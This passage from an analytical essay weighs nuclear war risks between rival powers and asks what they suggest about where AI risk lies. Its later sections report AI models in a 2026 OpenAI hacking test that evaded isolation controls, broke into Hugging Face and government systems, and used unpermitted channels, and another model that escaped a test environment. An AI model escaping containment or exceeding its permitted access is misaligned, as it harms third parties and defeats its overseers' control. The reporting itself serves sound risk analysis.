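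A superpower war would not necessarily produce 150 Tg of soot, either. Rodriguez takes 50 Tg as the threshold for a severe nuclear winter. In Rethink Priorities' *Updated estimates of the severity of a nuclear war*, she puts the chance that a US–Russian war would reach it at about 11 per cent, up from just under 1 per cent before she revised her assumptions. On her figures, most superpower wars would produce less than 50 Tg, in the same range as the South Asian wars that Toon and colleagues describe. A superpower war aimed mainly at missile silos could even produce less soot than a regional war aimed at cities, though such a war would probably be hard to keep away from cities once it had begun.

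## Where does most of the danger lie once likelihood and severity are combined?

A war between Russia and NATO seems slightly more likely than a catastrophic one between India and Pakistan and could kill many more people, but the sums below only partly support the conclusion that it carries most of the danger. They are an illustration, not a published forecast. The probabilities come from the 2024 survey, which implies a rough chance by 2045 of 1.3 per cent for Russia and NATO and 0.95 per cent for India and Pakistan. The death tolls come from the studies of explosions and nuclear winter.

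### Expected deaths in the two wars

The expected deaths below are totals for the roughly 20 years to 2045.

| Assumption | Russia–NATO: deaths | Expected deaths | India–Pakistan: deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither war causes famine | 88 million | 1.1 million | 50–125 million | 0.5–1.2 million |
| Both wars cause famine | 5 billion | 65 million | 2 billion | 19 million |
| Only the Russia–NATO war does | 5 billion | 65 million | 50–125 million | 0.5–1.2 million |
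| Both wars produce 27 Tg of soot | 1.4 billion | 18 million | 1.4 billion | 13 million |
| Only the India–Pakistan war causes famine | 51 million | 0.7 million | 926 million | 9 million |

Without famine, a superpower war and a war between India and Pakistan have about the same expected deaths. The figure of 88 million deaths in a superpower war is Luisa Rodriguez's pessimistic estimate. Her central estimate for Rethink Priorities is 51 million, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 75 million. That lowers the expected deaths from a superpower war to about 0.7 million, fewer than from a war between India and Pakistan if they used 50-kiloton weapons. But if the superpowers fired thousands of weapons at cities and killed 360 million people, the expected deaths from their war would rise to 4.7 million.

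If a Russia-NATO war and an India-Pakistan war would both cause famine, the Russia-NATO war poses more than three times as much danger. The chance of an India-Pakistan war would have to rise from 0.95 to 3.25 per cent for the two dangers to be equal. If only the Russia-NATO war would cause famine, it poses at least 50 times as much danger.

The older probabilities in PS21's *Is the risk of nuclear war rising?* (2015) would narrow the gap in expected deaths, because they put the chance of nuclear war between India and Pakistan at 9 per cent, about twice the figure for Russia and NATO. If each war caused a famine, expected deaths would be about 235 million for a war between Russia and NATO and 180 million for one between India and Pakistan. Both totals are too high, because many of the exchanges PS21 counted would be too small to cause a famine.

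### How much depends on the worst wars

The figure of 5 billion deaths is the least certain number in the table, because some superpower wars would barely pass the survey's threshold of 10 million. Rethink Priorities estimates that an American strike aimed only at Russia's nuclear forces and related military sites would kill between 4.9 and 14 million people there, with an average of 9.7 million. The 1.3 per cent therefore covers wars whose death tolls differ several hundredfold.

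If only one in ten Russia–NATO catastrophes led to a famine that killed 5 billion people, and the rest killed 88 million each, expected deaths would fall from 65 million to 7.5 million. The catastrophes that led to famine would still account for 6.5 million of those. If one in ten India–Pakistan catastrophes killed 2 billion, the India–Pakistan figure would be between 2.3 and 3 million. Both totals would be far smaller than before, but the ratio between them would be roughly the same.

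The superpowers' lead shrinks if they hit fewer cities. In *How bad would nuclear winter caused by a US-Russia nuclear exchange be?*, Rodriguez (2019) estimated that such a war would produce 13 to 67 Tg of soot and a famine that killed 2.7 to 7.5 billion people. At a 1.3 per cent chance, that is 35 to 98 million expected deaths, a range that includes the 65 million in the table.

But much of that range overlaps with the 16 to 37 Tg of soot that Toon and colleagues expect from a 250-weapon war between India and Pakistan. The same amount of soot has the same effect on harvests in other countries, whichever country's cities it came from. If an amount near the bottom of Rodriguez's range could starve 2.7 billion people, so could the South Asian war, and its expected deaths would then be about 26 million. The fourth row of the table shows the same comparison with Xia and colleagues' lower famine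 figures. When both wars produce equal soot, a war between Russia and NATO has more expected deaths only because it is slightly more likely.

In the last row, India and Pakistan pose much more danger than the superpowers, but that result depends on the superpowers mostly sparing each other's cities while South Asian cities burn fiercely.

### What the false-alarm model would change

The survey may understate the chance of a war between the superpowers. Barrett and colleagues put the median risk that a false alarm starts one at 0.9 per cent a year, or about 16.5 per cent over 20 years. That is nearly 13 times the survey-based figure for Russia and NATO. At that risk, expected deaths would be 14.5 million even without famine, about 12 times the highest figure for India and Pakistan.

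The model matters even to someone who mostly disbelieves it. A person who gave it a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise trusted the survey, would put the chance of war at 2.8 per cent and expected deaths without famine at 2.5 million, twice the highest South Asian figure. Strictly, an expected-deaths calculation should use the model's average of 2 per cent a year, not its median.

But the model deserves little weight, because its figure for the chance that a leader would launch rests on almost no evidence. Barrett and colleagues first treat every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then adjust for what has happened. After n false alarms without a launch, this method gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2). They knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, so the result is one in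 three, which mostly reflects the starting assumption. They acknowledge that the method is better at producing a range than a best estimate.

If false alarms can start a war only during a crisis, the model's median falls to 0.3 per cent a year, or about 5.8 per cent over 20 years. That is still more than four times the survey-based figure. In this version, the risk rises with the frequency of crises. In 2013 Barrett and colleagues thought their crisis rate was probably too high because it came mainly from the Cold War, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since weakened the case for a lower rate.

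The model also raises the risk estimate for only one side of the comparison. A similar model for India and Pakistan would have to weigh their shorter missile flight times against their practice of storing warheads separately. It might well raise their estimate too, but probably by less.

### Rodriguez's ranking

A simpler method produced a similar order. In *Which nuclear wars should worry us most?*, Rodriguez (2019) scored each possible war from 1 to 3 on arsenal size, population size and probability, then added the three scores. She took the probabilities from PS21, after correcting what she believed were typing errors. The United States and Russia came first, and India and Pakistan second. Wars between China and the United States, India or Russia came third.

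Adding scores can mislead because expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. A war with no chance of happening causes no expected deaths, but this system would still give it 1 point for probability and up to 6 for the other two factors. Addition works like multiplication only if each extra point multiplies expected harm by the same number. When Rethink Priorities published the ranking on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked what that number was, and the post does not give one.

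Two wars with the same score can have very different expected deaths, depending on how much each point multiplies deaths or probability. Suppose one war scores 3 for arsenals and 1 for probability, another scores 1 and 3, and their populations are equal, so the wars tie. If each extra point for arsenals means ten times as many deaths, and each extra point for probability means a war twice as likely, the first war would cause 100 times as many deaths as the second but be a quarter as likely. Its expected deaths would be 25 times higher.

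The scores also count severity twice, through arsenals and populations, but probability only once. This suits Rodriguez's purpose, since she was most worried about a nuclear winter severe enough to threaten human extinction, so she looked for wars with large arsenals. It is less suitable for a comparison based on 10 million deaths, because India and Pakistan have enough weapons to kill that many people. Her top two rankings match most rows of the expected-deaths table, but this is weak confirmation, because the superpowers' large arsenals helped put them first.

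### Regrouping the survey's shares

Expected deaths give most weight to the largest wars. The shares from Williams and colleagues count all catastrophes above 10 million deaths equally, so someone who mainly wants to know where the next one would start can use those shares directly.

The answer depends on the rule for grouping the wars. The table counts China as a leading power alongside the United States and Russia, and uses the shares in Williams and colleagues' summary.

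| Wars that count as leading-power wars | Leading powers | Remaining named pairs | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia–NATO and China–United States | 39% | 53% | 8% |
| The same, plus Korea | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| The same, plus Korea and Israel–Iran | 73% | 19% | 8% |

The three regional pairs account for more than half of the danger under the first rule, and the leading powers do under the second. The American commitment to defend the South is a good reason to include Korea.

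Israel and Iran are a harder case. The United States had not yet bombed Iran when participants answered the question in the spring of 2024. It has since done so in two wars, so 73 per cent now better describes who would probably fight. But the participants may have been thinking of a war without the United States, and American involvement in a conventional war does not mean that American nuclear weapons would cause the deaths.

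Newer nuclear states also contribute to the danger of these wars. North Korea's bomb makes a Korean war much more likely to turn nuclear, and Iran's programme is the main reason to fear a nuclear war with Israel. Wars that would probably involve a leading power account for up to 73 per cent of the danger, and wars involving a state that acquired or sought the bomb outside the treaty's five account for at least 53 per cent. The two figures add up to more than 100 because both include Korea and Israel–Iran, which together account for 34 per cent. India and Pakistan are the only pair in the survey that would probably fight without a leading power.

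The leading powers matter more in the Korean case once severity is counted. The survey implies about a 1 per cent chance of a Korean nuclear catastrophe by 2045. Suppose that nine in ten such catastrophes each killed 10 million people, while the tenth drew in China or Russia and led to a famine that killed 5 billion. The contained wars would account for 90,000 expected deaths and the wider war for 5 million, so almost all the expected deaths would come from the large arsenals.

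### The Cold War and today

The answer is much clearer for the Cold War and doesn't depend on a survey. Most of the danger lay with the superpowers, which owned almost all the world's warheads. Until Pakistan had a weapon, around 1990, no two hostile newer nuclear states could have fought a nuclear war with each other. These states added to the danger mainly when their wars drew in the superpowers, as the Arab-Israeli war did in 1973.

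The superpowers have also had much longer for something to go wrong. They have been nuclear rivals for 77 years, and India and Pakistan have openly been nuclear rivals for 28. If each pair had always run the annual risk that the 2024 survey implies for it now, using the figure for Russia and NATO for the superpowers, the superpowers would have built up nearly four times as much risk of catastrophe. The true ratio is probably higher, because a year like 1962 was far more dangerous than an average one.

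Today the superpowers' arsenals are smaller and there are more pairs of hostile nuclear states. A government that wanted to prevent any catastrophe above 10 million deaths could not concentrate on the leading powers' rivalries alone, since those account for only 39 per cent of the danger in the survey. A government that wanted to reduce expected deaths should probably still put Russia and NATO first, because a war between them accounts for more expected deaths if it is much more likely than a South Asian war to burn large numbers of cities. Even slight confidence in the false-alarm model strengthens the case for putting them first.

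A war between China and the United States could add to the danger from the leading powers. The survey implies a chance of about 0.65 per cent by 2045, half the figure for Russia and NATO. China has far fewer warheads than Russia, but a war that burned crowded Chinese cities could still produce a lot of soot. If it caused a famine that killed 2 billion people, it would add 13 million expected deaths, about two-thirds of the India–Pakistan figure for a famine of the same size.

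## What does the nuclear record suggest about where AI risk lies?

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) expect its dangers to resemble those of the Cold War, with the worst coming from the companies and governments in the lead. The argument from concentration runs as follows:

1. The nuclear wars that could kill the most people require the largest arsenals.
2. The superpowers built those arsenals in a race with each other.
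3. Their own mistakes, such as false alarms, brought them close to war.
4. A few companies in two rival countries build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given date.
5. The gravest AI risks therefore lie with those companies and countries.

The nuclear premises are only partly sound. The first holds for the very largest wars, but a war between India and Pakistan could also be a catastrophe. The second is sound. The third is weaker than it seems, because officers dismissed most of the false alarms while other checks were still in place.

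The conclusion also rests on the unstated assumption that the worst AI disasters require resources only the leading developers have. If a small group could do the same harm with a modest or stolen system, it would matter much less who builds the best ones.

### Deterrence for the leaders, denial for the rest

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, apply nuclear deterrence and nonproliferation to AI. They want the AI superpowers, mainly the United States and China, to deter each other and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small "rogue" states.

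Hendrycks and colleagues' main worry about the superpowers is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The first state to have it might be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces, for example by locating their submarines. A state that rushed to build it might also lose control of it. Either could happen if a state let AI systems do AI research with no people involved. If that made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that tried this at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lose control.

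Rivalry makes governments more willing to take risks. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a 10 per cent or higher risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was to fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

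Their remedy is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each superpower makes clear that it will sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for superintelligence. It would start with spying and covert interference in model training, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. A government that expects this has little reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes the situation, because large data centres are easy to find and very hard to protect.

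Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the threat to sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project, echoes mutual assured destruction in name. But it more closely resembles Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, or the American plans in the early 1960s to stop China from building a bomb, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival has done any harm, so it depends on guessing what a data centre is for. Officers who doubted a missile warning could check a second sensor, but a government that suspected a dangerous training run might have no comparable way to check.

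The attacks on Iraq and Iran are not encouraging precedents either, because outsiders knew less about both countries' nuclear programmes afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of the problem, since they want inspections to help states tell a destabilising project from a data centre that runs consumer services.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend denying terrorists and rogue states access to dangerous AI. Governments would track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, companies would guard their trained models against theft, and safeguards in the models would block misuse. They argue that, with help from AI, a group like Aum Shinrikyo, whose nerve gas killed 13 people in Tokyo, might make a dangerous pathogen. Because a pathogen spreads by itself, a small group could cause harm far out of proportion to its resources.

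The nuclear record gives this part of the strategy mixed support. Hendrycks and colleagues rely less on deterrence here because rogue actors are less predictable, which is close to what President Bush thought about rogue states. But deterrence seems to have worked on the newer nuclear states so far, including North Korea. Nobody knows whether it would restrain terrorists, because no terrorist group has ever had a nuclear weapon.

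Hendrycks and colleagues do not say which danger is greater. Many of their worst scenarios, including human extinction, come from a race between great powers, which fits the argument from concentration. But they also think a single person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable AI system without safeguards.

### Lessons from the first nuclear race

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It excludes works that made no recommendations, so most of those it covers are about how to govern AI rather than who is most likely to cause a disaster. Several still treat the leaders' behaviour as the central problem.

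The philosopher Toby Ord studied the years before the first atomic test and found that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that the leading AI team would also have rivals close behind it. The team would therefore have very little time for safety work if it left that work until its system was nearly ready.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed handing control of atomic energy to an international body. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed partly because of excessive secrecy and growing Cold War tension. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable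 to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, the leading powers may have to reach an understanding with each other before they can do much about anyone else. Even a government more worried about terrorists would then have a reason to deal with the leading powers first.

Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, also in Hatz's review, suggests that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

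### How concentrated is frontier AI?

By some measures, the United States and China dominate AI about as much as the United States and Russia dominate nuclear weapons. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research group that tracks the industry, puts the American share of AI computing power since 2022 at 72 per cent and the Chinese share at about 10 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025.

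| Measure | Leader | Second | Both together | Leader's lead over second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable nuclear warheads, January 2026 | Russia, 45% | United States, 38% | 83% | 1.2 times |
| AI computing power since 2022 | United States, 72% | China, 10% | 82% | 7 times |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | United States, 50 | China, 30 | About 84% | 1.7 times |

The shares for models are approximate because a model with authors in two countries counts for both.

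Most of the nuclear near-misses came from the rivalry between Washington and Moscow, but the rivalry that matters most for AI is between the United States and China. Russia is not among the seven places in Stanford HAI's chart of AI models for 2025. The AI rivals are also less evenly matched. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, whereas its warhead count is close to Russia's.

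China has done better in AI than its computing power would suggest. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, but that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent, although private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These investment figures exclude government money, so the real difference in spending is probably smaller.

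A state with many more warheads can destroy many more targets, but spending many times as much on AI has given the United States a lead of only months. This difference weakens the parallel between AI and nuclear arsenals. The lead could still be decisive if superintelligence arrived suddenly, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear. If progress is more gradual, the second power will have nearly the same abilities, and nearly the same chance of misusing them or losing control.

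AI development is also concentrated in a few companies. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025. Industry produced more than 90 per cent of them, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Frontier developers use much less than that to build and run their systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates their computing power in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, at 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. Together that is about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the AI Index's worldwide figure of 17.1 million.

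The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap, so Epoch cannot be sure which had more. If closely matched competitors are the most dangerous, the most worrying race may be among American companies, and an agreement between the United States and China would not necessarily slow it. The nuclear record is of little help here, because private firms never competed to own the most powerful bomb.

American controls on chip exports may increase this concentration. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Smuggling has the opposite effect. Epoch's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. These chips went to the second-ranked power, unlike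 A.Q. Khan's centrifuges.

Chip supply is even more concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making almost every leading AI chip. Experts in the 2024 nuclear survey already saw a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as a serious nuclear danger. AI gives both governments another reason to care who controls the island, so the AI race could add to the nuclear danger even if no AI system went wrong.

The fourth premise is therefore largely true of who builds the most capable systems, although open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run, have been only about four months behind since January 2026, by Epoch AI's measure. But AI is still at an early stage. In 1950 only the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and China, which Kennedy later feared as a reckless newcomer, is now one of the two leaders in AI. Today's concentration is better evidence of where the risk lies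 now than of where it will lie in 20 years.

### When the leaders' own systems broke out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also communicated through channels they had no permission to use. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

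The models seem to have had no wish to do damage. They were looking for answers that would help them pass the test, Fortune (2026) reports, and a Hugging Face employee who helped to write its account of the incident described the agent's behaviour as somewhat cautious. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human involvement.)

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the behaviour, which had first appeared more than two months before, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its models were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials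 and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis in August. According to Fortune, OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their work is not an outside check on the earlier warnings. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, and that reports of similar incidents at other laboratories followed.

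These incidents are almost the reverse of a nuclear false alarm. NORAD's officers had to find out that a reported attack was not happening. In 2026 an intrusion was happening, but the company behind it did not know, so it could not check as NORAD's officers had.

The nuclear false alarms of October 1962 and November 1979 both involved test or training tapes of an attack, and the Hugging Face intrusion also came out of a test. In both fields, the record depends on who publishes. Developers that disclose their AI incidents will look more careless than those that don't, as the United States does in lists of nuclear false alarms, so the incidents known so far can't show whether American or Chinese companies make more mistakes.

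The seriousness of the Hugging Face intrusion is better judged by how many safeguards remained. The test's isolation failed, as did OpenAI's monitoring and its response to earlier signs. Several safeguards also failed in the Goldsboro accident, but that accident came within one safety device of a nuclear explosion, whereas nothing in the published accounts suggests that the intrusion put any lives at risk. The intrusion is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its systems for a time, but it gives little reason to think that such a failure would end in catastrophe.

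An AI incident would be more like a false alarm if an agent entered another country's military network or power grid and the intrusion looked like a government's attack. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that hard-to-trace attacks could lead to escalation between great powers. Australia, as an American ally, had little reason to think Washington was attacking it, but Beijing might have been more suspicious.

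### Other states using the leaders' models

Some of the best evidence against the argument from concentration comes from the companies' reports of misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did most of the work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Earlier that year Anthropic had reported that North Koreans were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies under false identities, and that these jobs earned money for their government.

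The Chinese case fits the argument fairly well, since a leading power was using a rival's technology against foreign targets. The North Korean case fits it badly, because North Korea builds no frontier models but could still use one. Hendrycks and colleagues note that it had already stolen billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, so better AI would help it do more of both.

Counting these cases raises the same problem as counting a war between a superpower and a newer nuclear state. Both cases belong to an American company if the danger is assigned to whoever builds the system, but one belongs to China and the other to North Korea if it is assigned to whoever uses it. Similarly, Iran's centrifuges could count as a European danger because the designs came from Urenco, a Pakistani one because Khan sold them, or an Iranian one because Iran used them.

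The rule that places the risk with the builder is more useful for prevention. Urenco could not take back the designs that Khan copied, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can close a customer's account. Concentration also has an advantage, because a handful of companies can do a great deal to stop misuse by everyone else. They can do this only if they notice the misuse, keep their models from being stolen and do not publish them.

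None of these accidents or cases of misuse came anywhere near killing 10 million people. The nuclear record best supports the argument from concentration for the worst outcomes, though even there a regional war leaves some doubt. For catastrophes just above the threshold, respondents to the 2024 survey placed part of the danger outside the leading powers' wars, however those wars are grouped. If AI were similar, governments that watched only the leaders would miss some of the danger of a smaller catastrophe.

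### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline after the Cuban crisis, but the United States and China agreed to set up something similar for AI before any comparable crisis between them. On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which differ mainly in their terms. The American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese one uses "AI".

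In November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said each side would use the channel to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing these practices may be difficult. Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz also reviews, studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. He found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical work and considerable trust, because each side risked revealing secrets.

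After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account was vaguer, with Xinhua reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

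The two leaders disagreed more about rules. Trump opposed global AI regulation at the summit, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States had also just imposed new limits on AI chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists among the threats to better relations. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right about why the Baruch Plan failed, China is unlikely to accept American safety proposals that seem designed to keep it behind.

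According to Veja, the two governments had still not settled the details of the channel on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. They seem to have published no details by early December. The two leaders were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. A working line would not be enough by itself, since American officials could not reach Beijing by hotline in the crises of 1999 and 2001. The sender also has to know that something has gone wrong. In July OpenAI did not know that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the American government could not have learned it from the company in time to warn anyone.

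## Where does the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI break down?

The United States first tested a nuclear weapon in 1945. The Soviet Union followed four years later, and North Korea 61 years later. AI spreads far faster, and the two technologies also differ in other ways. Some differences make the leading AI developers more dangerous than a comparison with the superpowers suggests. Others shift the danger towards latecomers, meaning the states, groups and individuals who gain an ability after the leaders have developed it.

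### Months instead of decades

Nuclear weapons have spread one government at a time. Ten states have built them in eight decades, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. But once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, anyone with suitable hardware can have the model the same day. The best of these open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

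The AI Security Institute, a British government body, measured the lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026. The paper covers GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The institute also tested models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

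It is less clear that open-weight models are steadily catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025, slightly shorter than the later figure. It also lists a lag in hacking of six to seven months in October 2026. CAISI, the British institute's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models at turning flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

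*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private tests. All these figures also cover only models that people outside the company could test, and the leading companies have better ones that they have not released.

Even a lag of seven months is short enough to move the risk of misuse towards latecomers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers had used DeepSeek's open-weight model against organisations in 14 countries.

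The best reply is that the leaders in AI still reach every dangerous ability first, and that a few months can be a large lead. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a rival four months behind would lack advances that now take more than three years to develop. The fast spread of AI is therefore weak evidence of who would first build a system too powerful to control.

### Uranium, weights and chips

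Bomb designs have leaked for decades, but a bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make in secret. Libya had weapon documents but never enriched any uranium. Model weights are more like the design and the material together, because anyone who copies them needs only hardware to run them.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments could enforce nuclear non-proliferation, at enormous cost, because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. They think AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the best models within months.

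In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors could monitor mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, but AI has. The cost of training the best model rises each year, while the cost of matching any given level of performance soon falls sharply. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

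Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends chip controls to some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Zhipu's next flagship model was already late, and the rule could delay it until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said that losing all overseas computing could increase the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. These are predictions from unnamed insiders, and Chinese developers may be able to replace some of the lost computing power with Huawei's chips.

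Developers can make up for some of the shortage of computing power by distillation, training one model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation attempts by several Chinese companies, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the improvements in its Kimi K3 model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would slow updates to existing models, but that a shortage of computing power would do more to delay new flagship models, which need far more of it for their basic training.

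Chip controls therefore help keep the number of leading developers small, which concentrates the risk of building the most powerful systems. They do little about abilities that already exist. Toner thinks they are useless against someone with eight processors in a basement but can realistically limit who builds a cluster of several hundred thousand.

Some uses of AI do face a physical bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker who learned from a model how to make a pathogen would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Libya failed at a similar stage with its centrifuges. Governments can also screen orders for synthetic DNA, whichever model the customer used. A cyberattack involves no comparable physical step, so freely copied models shift the risk of hacking towards latecomers more than they shift the risk of biological attack.

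### Harm that nobody ordered

A warhead does nothing until somebody fires it or an accident sets it off. Even the false alarms could have started a war only if a leader had believed them. An AI system that acts on its own could do harm that no government, company or user chose, particularly if it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney count this as a basic difference in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). A state can store warheads for decades, hoping never to use them, but an advanced AI system might escape control.

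This difference, more than any other, shifts the risk toward the leading developers, because their models can endanger everyone else before they are sold or published. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an internal test. A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that a system for approving public releases misses some of the most serious future risks, which might come from companies' internal use of their models.

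At least one leading developer has begun to act as if AI were a hazard. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow more time for safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed considering a speed limit on AI systems that help to improve themselves. A company may gain from advertising how powerful its next model will be, but a two-month delay in a close race is a real disadvantage.

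Latecomers could lose control of an AI system too. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the British institute, though it did not try to enter other companies' websites. Once a developer has published such a model, anyone can run a copy without monitoring. The leaders will face each new version of the problem first because they are ahead, but latecomers may still face it afterward.

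Other critics doubt the problem will be this severe. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI could make matters much worse. The evidence so far does not settle the disagreement. AI systems have escaped their test environments, which no warhead could do, but none is known to have caused a disaster.

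### Stockpiles and thresholds

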